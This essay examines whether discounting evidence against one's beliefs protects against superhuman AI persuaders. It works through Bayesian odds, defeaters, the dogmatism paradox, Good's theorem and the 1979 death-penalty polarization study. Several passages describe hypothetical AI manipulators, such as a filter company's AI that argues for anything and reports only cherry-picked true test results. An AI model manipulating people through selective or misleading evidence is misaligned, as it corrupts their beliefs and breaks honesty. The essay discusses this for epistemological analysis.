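# Is discounting evidence that contradicts your priors a sound defense against superhuman persuaders?

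## Priors, evidence and what discounting means

Discounting contrary evidence means giving a fact or an argument less weight than its face value because it contradicts something one already believes. In the extreme form, which most people would call closed-mindedness, the listener gives it no weight. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text conversation. A person who expects to lose every argument with a machine might wonder whether to decide beforehand that losing will not change their mind. Whether this is a sound defence depends partly on how probability works and partly on who is doing the persuading.

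### One listener, one argument

Suppose a woman is 95% sure that her town's tap water is safe to drink. An AI gives her a strong argument that it isn't, citing old lead pipes and a run of odd test results, and she can't find the flaw in it. How sure should she be now?

Her 95% is her prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. The AI's argument is contrary evidence because, taken at face value, it lowers the probability of what she believes. How far it should lower it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim, here that the water is unsafe, is true than if it is false. If she would be ten times as likely to meet an argument this good in a town with bad water as in a town with good water, the ratio is 10. If she would be equally likely to meet it in either town, the ratio is 1, and the argument gives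 her no reason to change her estimate.

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1 that the water is safe. The argument multiplies the "unsafe" side by ten:

19 : 1 becomes 19 : 10, and 19 / (19 + 10) ≈ 66%.

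So she should become much less confident but still think the water is probably safe. A neighbour who started at 50% and heard the same argument should drop to about 9%. They end up far apart because they had different priors, but neither treated the argument unfairly, since both gave it the same weight.

Doctors routinely learn to reason like this. Harvard's teaching video *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's* applies the same multiplication to patients with a tick bite and suspected Lyme disease. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, works through a group with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, so the patient is still more likely healthy than sick, which a doctor who looked only at the positive test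 would get wrong. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes' rule* notes, when a disease is rare enough, even fairly strong evidence for it can leave it improbable.

Letting a prior count is ordinary good reasoning, but discounting goes a step further. Suppose the woman agrees that the argument would normally deserve a ratio of 10, but gives it only 2 because she doesn't believe the conclusion. Her odds become 19 to 2, or about 90%. She has counted her earlier belief twice, once in the 19 and again in the lowered ratio.

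The difference grows with every new argument. Three independent arguments, each with a ratio of 10, would take her from 19 to 1 down to 19 to 1,000, or about 2%. If she cuts each ratio to 2, she ends at 19 to 8 and is still 70% sure. If she cuts each ratio to 1, she stays at 95% however many arguments she hears. Enough evidence can overcome a strong prior, but discounting weakens the evidence itself, and at the limit removes its effect entirely. Anyone who recommends discounting therefore needs a reason beyond already having been fairly sure.

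### Four policies under one name

People who advise against being argued out of one's beliefs may mean different things. The simplest is avoidance, as when the woman closes the chat before the AI brings up the pipes. Her probability doesn't change because no evidence has reached her, and she never learns how good the argument would have been.

Or she might read the whole thing, follow it, fail to answer it, and ignore it. Her confidence at the end is again 95%, but her position is more awkward because she now holds a belief despite an argument against it that she can't fault. Some philosophers think she may do so if she really knows the water is safe. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) defends ignoring all the evidence against something one knows. Ignoring the argument differs in practice from avoiding it, because someone who has heard it can still look up the test results next week,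 or mention them to a friend who works for the water company.

A milder policy is to give contrary evidence less weight, as she did when she cut the ratio from 10 to 2. Enough contrary evidence could then still correct her in principle, but how much she would need depends on the size of the cut, and the policy includes no rule for choosing that size.

The remaining policy is to lower her trust in the source. Unlike the others, it works through source reliability, which is how strongly a source's statements depend on the truth. Suppose an honest AI would produce an argument this strong half the time if the water were unsafe and one time in twenty if it were safe, which gives the ratio of 10. An AI that works for a water-filter company and can argue convincingly for anything would produce one every time, whether or not the water is safe. If she thinks she is equally likely to be hearing from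 either AI, her chance of hearing such an argument is 75% if the water is unsafe and 52.5% if it is safe. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.4, and her confidence falls only from 95% to 93%.

That is a smaller move than she made by cutting the ratio to 2, and she made that cut without holding the argument's conclusion against it. One way to tell whether a cut is discounting is to check whether only people who already believe the tap water is safe would make it. Hers passes this test, because a neighbour who already thinks the water is poisonous has just as much reason to distrust a filter company and should make the same cut.

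Someone with good reason to discount evidence can look like someone who has made up his mind in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes an auditor who foresees that someone will give him a biased list of facts, and who ignores the facts when the list arrives. He has evidence about how the list was made, and doesn't set it aside simply because it conflicts with what he thinks he knows.

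### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

In philosophy, a defeater is a consideration that cancels or weakens a reason for believing something. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If Smith says it is raining and Jones, whom you consider equally reliable, says it is sunny, Jones's report rebuts Smith's. Pollock thinks that with nothing else to go on, you should believe neither.

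An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that your evidence does not support its conclusion. For example, if an object looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, and that red lamps can make things look red when they are not. The object's appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, although you have learned nothing to suggest that it is some other colour.

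Defeat can also be partial. Matthew McGrath uses the term for any reduction in how strongly a ground supports a belief, as well as for the complete loss of a justification. An undercutting defeater might lower a likelihood ratio from 10 to 4, or all the way to 1.

In the tap water example, the woman's existing grounds for thinking the water safe, such as last year's inspection, rebut the AI's argument and are already counted in the 19. The thought that the AI would have argued this way whether or not the water was safe undercuts the argument, so it properly lowers the ratio. Discounting evidence because it contradicts a prior treats a rebutting defeater as if it were an undercutting one. A prior can also bear on trust, because a source that keeps denying well-supported claims gives some grounds for doubting its reliability. Even then, the listener is lowering the ratio because of a judgement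 about the source, and that judgement can be wrong.

The case for setting contrary testimony aside is strongest when there is independent evidence that the testimony is unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a well-known example in which a witness sees Tom Grabit slip a library book under his coat. Tom's mother claims that Tom was out of the country and that his identical twin, John, was at the library. A witness who heard only this should have doubts. But Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar and John does not exist, and a witness who knows this can disregard her. The example is hard to apply to AI because people talking to a chatbot seldom have a comparable record of its lying or honesty.

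*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that once highly persuasive AI-generated arguments are common, and the systems behind them are not reliably truthful, people lose their warrant for beliefs formed through argument in general. It calls this "pervasive undercutting defeat". If this is right, the woman has a respectable reason to lower the ratio for any clever argument she meets. But if she came to trust the water because of a persuasive article, which an AI may also have written, she has the same reason to doubt her 95%. Undercutting lowers confidence in both sides' arguments and gives no special protection to whatever she believed when the conversation began.

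### Persuaders, manipulators and advisers

A persuader is anyone, human or AI, who chooses what to say in order to change a listener's beliefs. That includes a doctor urging a patient to take a diagnosis seriously as well as a con man. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses "persuasion" more broadly to include changing people's preferences, emotional states, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. Discounting evidence gives no protection against this broader kind of persuasion when the persuader relies on flattery or fear and offers no evidence.

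Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts most accounts of it into three groups: influence that bypasses or damages a person's reasoning, trickery, and pressure that stops short of force. None covers every case, since nagging is hardly a trick and Iago manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him. Trickery is the most relevant to a listener weighing arguments. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the entry, describes it well when she says a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound".

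A manipulator can mislead people without lying. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) lists methods of persuasion that include selecting true but misleading facts and running real experiments chosen for the effect their results will have. The filter company's AI could report only real test results and leave out the hundreds of clean ones. Checking each statement would reveal no errors.

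A superhuman persuader is substantially better than the best humans at changing minds, on several important dimensions, though it does not have to be a hypnotist or win every argument. Linch's rough scale runs from the median human, to the median professional doing their own job (a salesperson making sales, a diplomat negotiating), to the peak human, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, with the superhuman persuader above them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the persuader's audience to a child whom an intelligent adult talks into something against the child's interests. The comparison suggests why cleverness might be a poor defence, since the child can think about each thing the adult says and still reach the wrong conclusion.

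In December 2026 Linch rated AI systems somewhere between expert and peak human at persuasion in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the professional in the real world, where persuasion also involves long relationships and building movements. This is a judgement call, and Linch expects most researchers who run the experiments would rate the systems higher.

Skill at persuasion is separate from honesty. An aligned adviser, meaning an AI that tries to leave listeners with true beliefs and does not manipulate them, may still be superhumanly persuasive. It may also be mistaken, so listeners have reason to keep weighing its arguments even if they could be certain of its motives.

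### Two errors

A listener facing an unknown AI can err by believing a manipulator or by rejecting a true correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists both among the ways advanced AI could damage a society's ability to make good decisions. Under "super-persuasion", people come to believe more falsehoods because anyone can recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and marketers to argue for one. Under "stubbornness against persuasion", people become more sceptical of every argument because they expect such persuaders, which can happen even if the persuaders never fool anyone. They then lose much of the help that AI could give their reasoning.

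In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people took an online quiz for a reward while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model from Anthropic, tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. Their accuracy rose when Claude argued for correct answers and fell when it argued for incorrect ones. A quiz-taker who ignored everything Claude wrote would have avoided being misled but would also have missed the help.

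Philosophers disagree about how bad stubbornness is. Simion, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, treats resistance to easily available evidence as a malfunction of a person's capacity for forming beliefs. Defenders of closed-mindedness can answer that this capacity developed among human speakers, and that shutting it off may be sensible when the speaker isn't human.

Suppose the woman is 95% sure of each of a hundred claims and is well calibrated, so about five of them are false. If she ignores all contrary evidence, she keeps the ninety-five true beliefs but never corrects the five false ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on which claims the AI chooses to argue about. An aligned adviser that knows the facts will argue against the five false ones, while a manipulator will argue against whichever belief it gains most by changing, and most of the hundred are true.

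Which error does more harm also depends on the claim. If a manipulator fools her about the tap water, she buys a filter she doesn't need, but if she refuses a true correction, she goes on drinking lead. When someone is trying to persuade her to send her savings to a stranger, being fooled is far worse than being stubborn.

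## The newspaper reader who already knows: the dogmatism argument

A woman reads in The Times that Arsenal beat Chelsea last night. The report is correct and the paper is reliable, so most people would say she knows that Arsenal won. A copy of The Guardian lies on the next table. If it also reports an Arsenal win, her belief won't change. If it reports a different result, it will be wrong and might lead her to give up a true belief. She therefore seems to have nothing to gain by reading it.

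Her reasoning is an instance of the dogmatism argument, which says that anyone who knows a claim may ignore all evidence against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, Gilbert Harman published it in 1973, and Kripke's own text came out only in 2011. If the argument works, it justifies ignoring contrary evidence, which a strong prior can't do. A woman who is 95% sure that her tap water is safe has already counted her grounds in the 95%, so she can't count them again to dismiss new evidence. But if she knows the water is safe, then whatever an AI tells her to the contrary must be misleading, and she seems free to ignore it.

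### The premises

Harman's version takes three steps:

1. If the reader knows that Arsenal won, she knows that any evidence against it is evidence against something true, and so is misleading.
2. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
3. So once she knows that Arsenal won, she may disregard any future evidence that they didn't.

Kripke's version, which *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* quotes line by line, concerns a decision made in advance. It starts from closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and conclude a second because you know the first entails it, you know the second too. So a reader who knows that Arsenal won can also know that all evidence to the contrary is misleading. Kripke then adds a premise about action. If she knows that a kind of action leads to some consequence, and avoiding that consequence is all that matters to her, she should resolve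 now not to act that way. Here the action is accepting evidence that Arsenal didn't win, and the consequence is losing a true belief or gaining a false one. It follows that she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

In the dogmatism argument, calling evidence "misleading" means only that it counts against a truth. An honest report by a careful journalist can be misleading in this sense. Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that in ordinary usage, two people can agree that a statistic is misleading while disagreeing about the claim it supports.

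Few philosophers accept the conclusion, but each premise looks harmless, and they disagree about which one to give up.

### When the second paper disagrees

Harman replies that evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the reader opens The Guardian and reads that Chelsea won. Two good papers now conflict, and she no longer knows who won. She therefore no longer knows that The Guardian's report is misleading, and has lost her reason for ignoring it. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* models this with numbers. If knowing requires a confidence of at least 0.95 and she starts at 0.96, a little contrary evidence is enough to push her below the threshold.

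Roy Sorensen made the reply more precise with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Sorensen knows that his car is in the parking lot, so he also knows that if his reliable colleague Doug reports seeing it towed, the report is misleading. When Doug does report this, Sorensen can't conclude that Doug is wrong, because after hearing the report he no longer knows that the "if" statement is true. He called such knowledge junk because it disappears just when one would want to use it.

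These replies work only if the new evidence is strong. Suppose that instead of The Guardian the reader picks up a gossip sheet with a poor record, and it reports a Chelsea win. Her confidence should drop a little, but she still knows that Arsenal won, and therefore that the sheet is misleading. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio pressed this case, and gave the name Entitlement to the principle that you may ignore evidence you know to be misleading, which is the second step of Harman's version. Her challenge, as *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson, 2024) presents it, is that anyone who relies on Harman's reply must either reject Entitlement, which sounds obviously true, or accept dogmatism about weak evidence. Such dogmatism would be more dangerous than it sounds, because a reader who ignores each weak report as it arrives could ignore a hundred of them, even if together they should have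 changed her mind.

Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, rejects Entitlement. In one example, you know that your friend Philip, a champion swimmer, won't drown today, and then you see him go into the gym for a swim. This is very slight evidence that he will drown, and you know it is misleading. It still makes his drowning a little more likely than if he had stayed at home, and if you also hear that the tiles are slippery and the water is making people dizzy, it makes sense to warn him. Knowing that evidence points to a false conclusion doesn't show that anything is wrong with the evidence, whereas learning that your informant is drunk does. Pollock calls the second kind of discovery an undercutting defeater.

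One might object that the reader would then be lowering her confidence in something she knows is true, and so knowingly becoming less accurate. Ye answers with a bet that pays two dollars if you have hands and kills you if you don't. You know you have hands, but you would be foolish to accept, because knowledge usually leaves a small chance of error, and here an error would kill you. Likewise, the reader who lowers her confidence slightly guards against the chance that The Times got it wrong.

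Ye allows one exception. A sports fan is 90% confident of a result she read in an excellent newspaper, then drops to 80% when a weaker one contradicts it. She still thinks she knows the result, so she looks for a reason the weaker newspaper got it wrong, and decides that one of its few bad reporters must have written the story. That would be a reason to distrust the story, and Ye thinks it could bring her partway back to 90%. But if the drop to 80% already allowed for the newspaper's bad reporters, going back up counts them twice. A person could dismiss every critic this way, by inferring that each one is unreliable from the fact that they disagree.

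Scientists face the same temptation. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher used droplets to measure the charge of the electron, they set aside some drops whose readings fell too far from the plausible range. The cleaned data gave a more precise value, and Millikan won the Nobel Prize in 1923. The historian Gerald Holton went through the notebooks in 1978 and was shocked at how much contrary data Millikan had left out. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Rachel Fraser considers this viciously circular, while a defender would compare it to removing stray pieces from a jigsaw once the rest fits together. The defender has a point if the fit among the remaining data is independent evidence that the discarded drops were faulty. But if the only thing wrong with a drop was its reading, discarding it made the result look more certain than the full set of measurements justified.

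### Does she know that the other evidence misleads?

Simpson keeps Entitlement but disputes the first step. In Simpson's example, Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class. She also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, she would have no good reason to think Bobbie mistaken. So although Elena knows there is an exam, she isn't in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. Simpson therefore denies that deducing the second claim from the first always yields knowledge, and adds to closure the condition that the person has no defeater for the conclusion.

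This matches how people treat everyday knowledge, but it has a drawback. Given what "misleading" means here, Elena's deduction is about as simple as a deduction can be, and Ye finds in it none of the features that usually make closure fail. Assaf Sharon and Levi Spectre, in *Dogmatism repuzzled* (2010), think the puzzle seriously challenges closure.

Simpson's answer also permits closed-mindedness in many cases. Someone who has studied the climate models and the rival explanations can conclude that an oil executive's flimsy denial is misleading, and may ignore it. Simpson has resolved to ignore any evidence that black people are inherently criminal, and sees nothing wrong with that. On this view, whether you may close your mind depends on how good your evidence is, and people are often poor judges of that.

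This difficulty suggests another reply, that nobody can follow a rule about what they know, only one about what they think they know. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* makes a related distinction between two senses of "should". Bernadette is gravely ill and, unknown to her, the cup in front of her holds a cure. In one sense she should drink it, but she has no reason to. Similarly, an all-seeing narrator might say that the newspaper reader should ignore The Guardian, but she couldn't use that as advice.

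This reply doesn't fully solve the paradox, since some people presumably know that they know certain things, and the argument can be rerun for them. But the reply is right about policies. Followed exactly, "ignore evidence against what you know" would never protect a false belief, because nobody can know something false. In practice, people who try to follow it will ignore evidence against whatever they feel sure of, and some of that is false.

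### Deciding before you look

Harman's reply explains why the reader can't ignore The Guardian once she has read it. Kripke objected that his argument was about what she resolves to do before reading it, while she still knows that Arsenal won. She could take a pill that fixes the belief in place. Or she could avoid anyone who might disagree, and even hire what Beddor calls an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep contrary evidence away.

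Beddor splits the problem in two. He applies a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka to the plan to hear the evidence and ignore it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. The money would arrive tomorrow morning, so by the afternoon you'll have no reason to drink, whether or not you were paid. You can foresee this tonight, so many philosophers conclude that you can't rationally form the intention. Similarly, if it will be irrational to ignore strong evidence once you have it, you can't rationally plan to ignore it.

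Avoidance is harder to rule out, because the reader who leaves The Guardian on the table never has any evidence to mishandle. Here Beddor relies on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that if evidence costs nothing, looking at it before you decide never has a lower expected value than deciding without it, and has a higher one if it might change your choice. In symbols, where *s* ranges over the possible facts, *e* over what you might learn, *a* over your options and *u* is how good the outcome would be:

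max over *a* of Σ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ P(*s* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*)].

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the average value of choosing after you look. The right side can't be smaller, because you could always look and then choose what you would have chosen anyway.

Suppose The Times leaves the reader 90% sure that Arsenal won, and The Guardian gets results right 95% of the time, with mistakes that are independent of those in The Times. If she doesn't read The Guardian, she has a 90% chance of being right. If she reads it, there is a 4.5% chance that she will give up a true belief and a 9.5% chance that she will correct a false one, so her chance of being right rises to 95%. If The Guardian were right only 80% of the time, she would still think that Arsenal probably won after reading a contrary report, so reading it would leave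 her no worse off.

Graham Oddie proved a matching result in 1997 for people who care about accuracy and have no decision to make. Given a reasonable way of scoring accuracy, updating on free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's beliefs.

The theorem applies only when getting the evidence uses up nothing the reader values, so it doesn't cover spending a week on conspiracy literature. The reader must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Salow adds that she must be certain nothing false will enter her evidence. Even then, the gain is only an average, so The Guardian might still mislead her this time. Beddor notes that people who care especially about avoiding the worst outcome may prefer not to look, though philosophers disagree about whether that preference is rational.

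Good's answer also depends on the chance that the reader is wrong. If she leaves out every possibility that conflicts with what she knows, either The Guardian confirms her belief and nothing changes, or it contradicts her belief and she loses a true one. Beddor's remedy is to restore the possibility that Arsenal lost. Salow objects that this means either that knowledge plays little part in deciding what to do, or that people lose their knowledge whenever they consider checking it.

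### Salow's suitcase

Salow wants an answer that works even for someone who reasons from beliefs without assigning them probabilities. The reader can't defend leaving The Guardian unread by saying that it *will* report a loss, since if she believed that, she should already doubt the win. She has to say that it *might*. Her argument then needs a principle that Salow calls Weak Dominance: if you justifiably believe that one option would turn out at least as well as another, and might turn out better, you should choose it. Leaving the paper unread seems to meet this condition, because it either makes no difference or saves a true belief.

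Salow's reply depends on a second principle, Preservation. It holds that if a fact is consistent with everything you are entitled to believe, you may keep all your beliefs when you discover it. If Preservation is true, the reader's argument fails, because she has nothing to fear from any report she thinks she might find. Suppose she thinks The Guardian might report a loss. Then such a report is consistent with everything she believes, so by Preservation she may still believe in the win after reading it.

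The football case supports this. Someone who trusts both papers and believes that Arsenal won should expect The Guardian to report the win too. If she thinks a paper might well get the result wrong, she considers it unreliable, and a conflicting report from it wouldn't shake her confidence. Salow compares the dogmatist to a schoolyard bully, who behaves badly because he isn't self-assured enough.

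Salow, though, offers a possible exception to Preservation. You pick up a suitcase and it feels like about 15 kg. Your sense of weight is decent but imperfect, so suppose you are entitled to believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg, and nothing more exact. Now suppose you learn that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. Your estimate was off by more than 2.5 kg, so you can no longer be confident that it was off by less than 3 kg. You have to give up your belief that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg, although what you learned was consistent with everything you believed.

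In this case Weak Dominance does support dogmatism. If the suitcase weighs 17.5 kg or less, checking won't affect your belief that it weighs less than 18. If it weighs more, checking will make you lose that belief, which you take to be true. So it seems you shouldn't check.

Salow replaces Weak Dominance with Conditional Dominance: choose an option if you justifiably believe that it would be better *if the two options don't turn out equally well*. The principles differ slightly when you expect both options to turn out equally well. If you believe that Hume died before 1800, you expect a bet that pays $100 if he did to be worth as much as a plain gift of $100. Weak Dominance doesn't settle which to choose. Under Conditional Dominance, you should take the gift, because it would be better if the two did differ.

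The difference matters more with the suitcase, because Conditional Dominance doesn't support dogmatism there. Checking makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. Supposing it does, you no longer believe that it weighs less than 18 kg. So you don't believe that keeping your belief would be better in the one situation where checking matters, and the argument against checking fails. The mistake was to judge the loss of the belief by what you think now, instead of by what you think on the supposition that the evidence has turned up.

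This diagnoses the reader's error well and explains why openness makes sense even for people who feel sure, because they should think that if strong contrary evidence did turn up, there would be a fair chance that they were wrong. It is a weaker argument for seeking out evidence. Conditional Dominance requires you to consult evidence that would settle the matter either way, but where the evidence might only leave you unsure, Salow must also assume that, when you are unsure, being undecided is a better bet for accuracy than keeping the belief.

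### Fantl's defence of the closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives the most thorough defence of closed-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He claims that an argument you can't answer is often weak evidence against what you believe. His case doesn't rely on the idea that knowledge makes contrary evidence disappear.

He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent a reasonable time on it, find each step compelling, and can't say what is wrong with it. Everyone meets such arguments for conclusions they know are false. A trick proof that 1 = 0 can fool a person who misses the step that divides by zero. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves have baffled people who knew that things move. A murderer still knows he is guilty when he finds a stranger's fingerprints on the weapon, though he may have no idea how they got there.

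Fantl thinks the same reasoning applies to controversial questions, even though clever people on the other side really are convinced. If you know something controversial as a layperson, you should expect there to be an argument against it that you couldn't fault. Able people have good reason to construct one, and it may use statistics or history that you can't assess. You can still know something when one could easily exist, just as people stumped by Zeno's paradoxes still know that things move. So when you meet such an argument, you often learn little that you didn't already expect. Fantl compares this to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Sam sees trouble at home in a magic mirror and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew evil things might be happening there when he chose to go on.

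Fantl argues that being wrong about something you have strong grounds for should surprise you more than meeting a misleading argument too clever for you to see through, which he says happens to him all the time. Thomas Kelly, who also defends scrutinising contrary evidence harder, similarly argues that your own limitations may be the best explanation of your failure to find a flaw. On this view, closed-minded people are being modest about their ability to spot flaws.

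In terms of likelihood ratios, Fantl's claim is that for many arguments the ratio is close to 1, because you would probably find the argument flawless whether or not its conclusion was true. You would then give the argument little weight because it is weak evidence, not because it contradicts your priors. This is consistent with Harman's reply, which works best when the new evidence is a surprise.

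Fantl adds that being an amateur can help. Someone who knows no statistics shouldn't be surprised if a statistical argument fools her, so her failure to find the flaw means little, whereas a statistician who can't find it has more reason to worry. If this is right, the defence gets stronger as the persuader gets more skilled, since nearly everyone is an amateur compared with a superhuman persuader.

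He also concludes that you often shouldn't engage open-mindedly with arguments you know are misleading, such as those for Holocaust denial, because that means being willing to lose confidence in something you know. In many cases, he thinks, you shouldn't engage with them closed-mindedly either, since that can require you to be insincere or disrespectful.

An obvious objection is that if convincing arguments are easy to produce, the ones that convinced you should count for little too. Fantl answers that the evidence itself supports your belief, not merely the fact that it strikes you as strong. That is a fair answer for the murderer, who remembers what he did, but it is much weaker for someone whose belief rests on an argument she read last year and couldn't fault either. Fantl accepts that knowledge is more fragile when the counterargument uses the same kind of evidence as the belief, and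 that someone who only just knows a thing may lose that knowledge to any good counterargument.

Nathan Ballantyne is more pessimistic about how often knowledge survives. In an example that Fantl discusses, you worked out careful views on government spending fifteen years ago and then stopped following the subject. A search now turns up hundreds of articles and books that may bear on the question, and some of the recent work clearly challenges your reasons. Ballantyne thinks your old belief is usually no longer rational. Fantl thinks knowledge survives more often than that, as when someone knows that vaccines don't cause autism without having read the literature that denies it. They disagree mostly about how many controversial beliefs have support that strong.

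Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowledge while dismissing counterarguments. Fantl, in the *Precis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies only that amateurs can be more immune than experts to misleading arguments in some ways and some situations. Amateurs can also be immune to good arguments, because a layperson who can't follow a misleading statistical proof can't follow a sound one either.

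Unlike Fantl, Baumann holds in *Knowledge and Dogmatism* that knowledge never entitles a person to ignore contrary evidence. That seems too strict for trick proofs that 1 = 0. But Fantl's defence begins with the words "if you know", and he admits to feeling much more comfortable with his own closed-mindedness than with other people's. He opens his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who grants that open-mindedness has limits in theory but thinks it almost always wise to advocate in practice, because people have so little of it.

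### A reader who can't trust her own reasoning

Good's theorem and Salow's argument both assume that you will handle the evidence rationally once you have it. Salow says so in a footnote, and grants that if you expect to handle it irrationally, avoiding or ignoring it need not be dogmatic. Beddor's example is a person who knows from experience that he gives too much weight to anything on BuzzFeed, and so sensibly stays away from it. Kripke, too, thought the dogmatic strategy was sometimes rational.

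This is a large concession for someone facing a superhuman persuader. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of a claim, and a manipulator will argue against it whether or not it is true, with a 60% chance of changing her mind either way. If she refuses to listen, she has a 90% chance of being right. If she listens, her chance of being right falls to 42%. A perfectly rational listener would recognize that the manipulator would have argued the same way regardless, give the argument a likelihood ratio of 1, and stay at 90%. The woman should stay away because she expects that she won't manage this in the middle of the conversation.

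But the concession supports avoiding a source, which is different from discounting whatever contradicts you. The man with the BuzzFeed problem should avoid BuzzFeed stories he would like to believe as well as those he wouldn't. His reason doesn't depend on already knowing the truth, since it applies equally to questions on which he has no opinion. It also doesn't justify discounting a story he has already read. For that, he needs a reason to distrust the story itself. In Salow's example, someone picks out a newspaper for you *because* it disagrees with you, and you may keep your belief after reading it, since choosing papers that way usually turns up false reports.

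The concession also protects true and false beliefs equally. Suppose Arsenal lost and The Times printed the wrong score. The woman at the café table would wrongly think she knew they had won, and her reasons for leaving The Guardian closed would seem just as good to her. If she also distrusted her own judgement, she would have one more reason not to open it, and she would keep believing that Arsenal won.

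## The capital punishment experiment and belief polarization

Psychologists have long suspected that people discount contrary evidence whether or not this is justified, in large part because of a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies to read, and afterwards both groups said they held their original views more strongly. The experiment became the standard demonstration that shared evidence can cause polarization, in which people with opposed beliefs move further apart. Later experiments have overturned much of that conclusion, but not the finding that people are more critical of evidence they dislike.

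### Forty-eight students and two invented studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Each student read a card giving only the result of a study on whether the death penalty deters murder, and rated how much it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining those ratings, and again rated the change in their views. Each student then repeated the process with a study that had the opposite result.

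One study compared crime rates before and after 14 states adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, each with one state that had the death penalty and one that didn't. In the version that found no deterrent effect, the murder rate was higher in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. Critics complained that ten other pairs might have given the opposite answer, and the researchers replied with a second set, in which seven of the ten comparisons had the same result.

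Lord, Ross and Lepper invented all of this material. They also varied which method was paired with which result, so that a preference for a method wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a conclusion.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated both studies poorly, but gave the one that contradicted them a lower score (−2.1) than the other (−0.3). By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

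Lord, Ross and Lepper called the pattern in the ratings biased assimilation: people readily accept evidence they agree with and find fault with equally good evidence that contradicts them. They thought this explained the polarization, and the arithmetic shows that it could. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and an opponent is 20% sure. They read two equally good studies that point in opposite directions, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The studies should cancel out, leaving both people's beliefs unchanged. But if each person cuts the contrary study's ratio from 10 to 2, the supporter's odds rise from 4:1 to 20:1, or 95%, and the opponent drops to 5%.

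Both have followed the same rule, and one of them is now much surer of something false, but the rule doesn't help them find out which one. Neither has learned anything that would justify such confidence, since researchers who study deterrence with real data have failed to reach a consensus, according to *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*.

One detail in the 1979 results doesn't fit this account well. After seeing only the result cards, both groups of students reported moving toward whichever result they had just read. Supporters said the study against deterrence had moved them 0.7 points away from the death penalty, and opponents said the study supporting deterrence had moved them 0.4 points toward it. They reported moving the other way only after they had read the methods and the criticisms. So they gave the contrary result some weight at first, rather than simply ignoring it, and then found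 reasons to discount it.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The students reported their own change of mind, which people are not very good at. A student who has just written an essay on what is wrong with the other side's study may say she has become "more in favour" to show which side she is on. It is safer to ask for her opinion before and after and calculate the difference.

The experiment also had no control group. Every student saw one study on each side, so there was nobody to compare them with.

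When researchers repeated the experiment, whether they found polarization depended on how they measured it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in people's own reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who started with no view and acquired one. They concluded that genuine polarization happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock say that no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarization.

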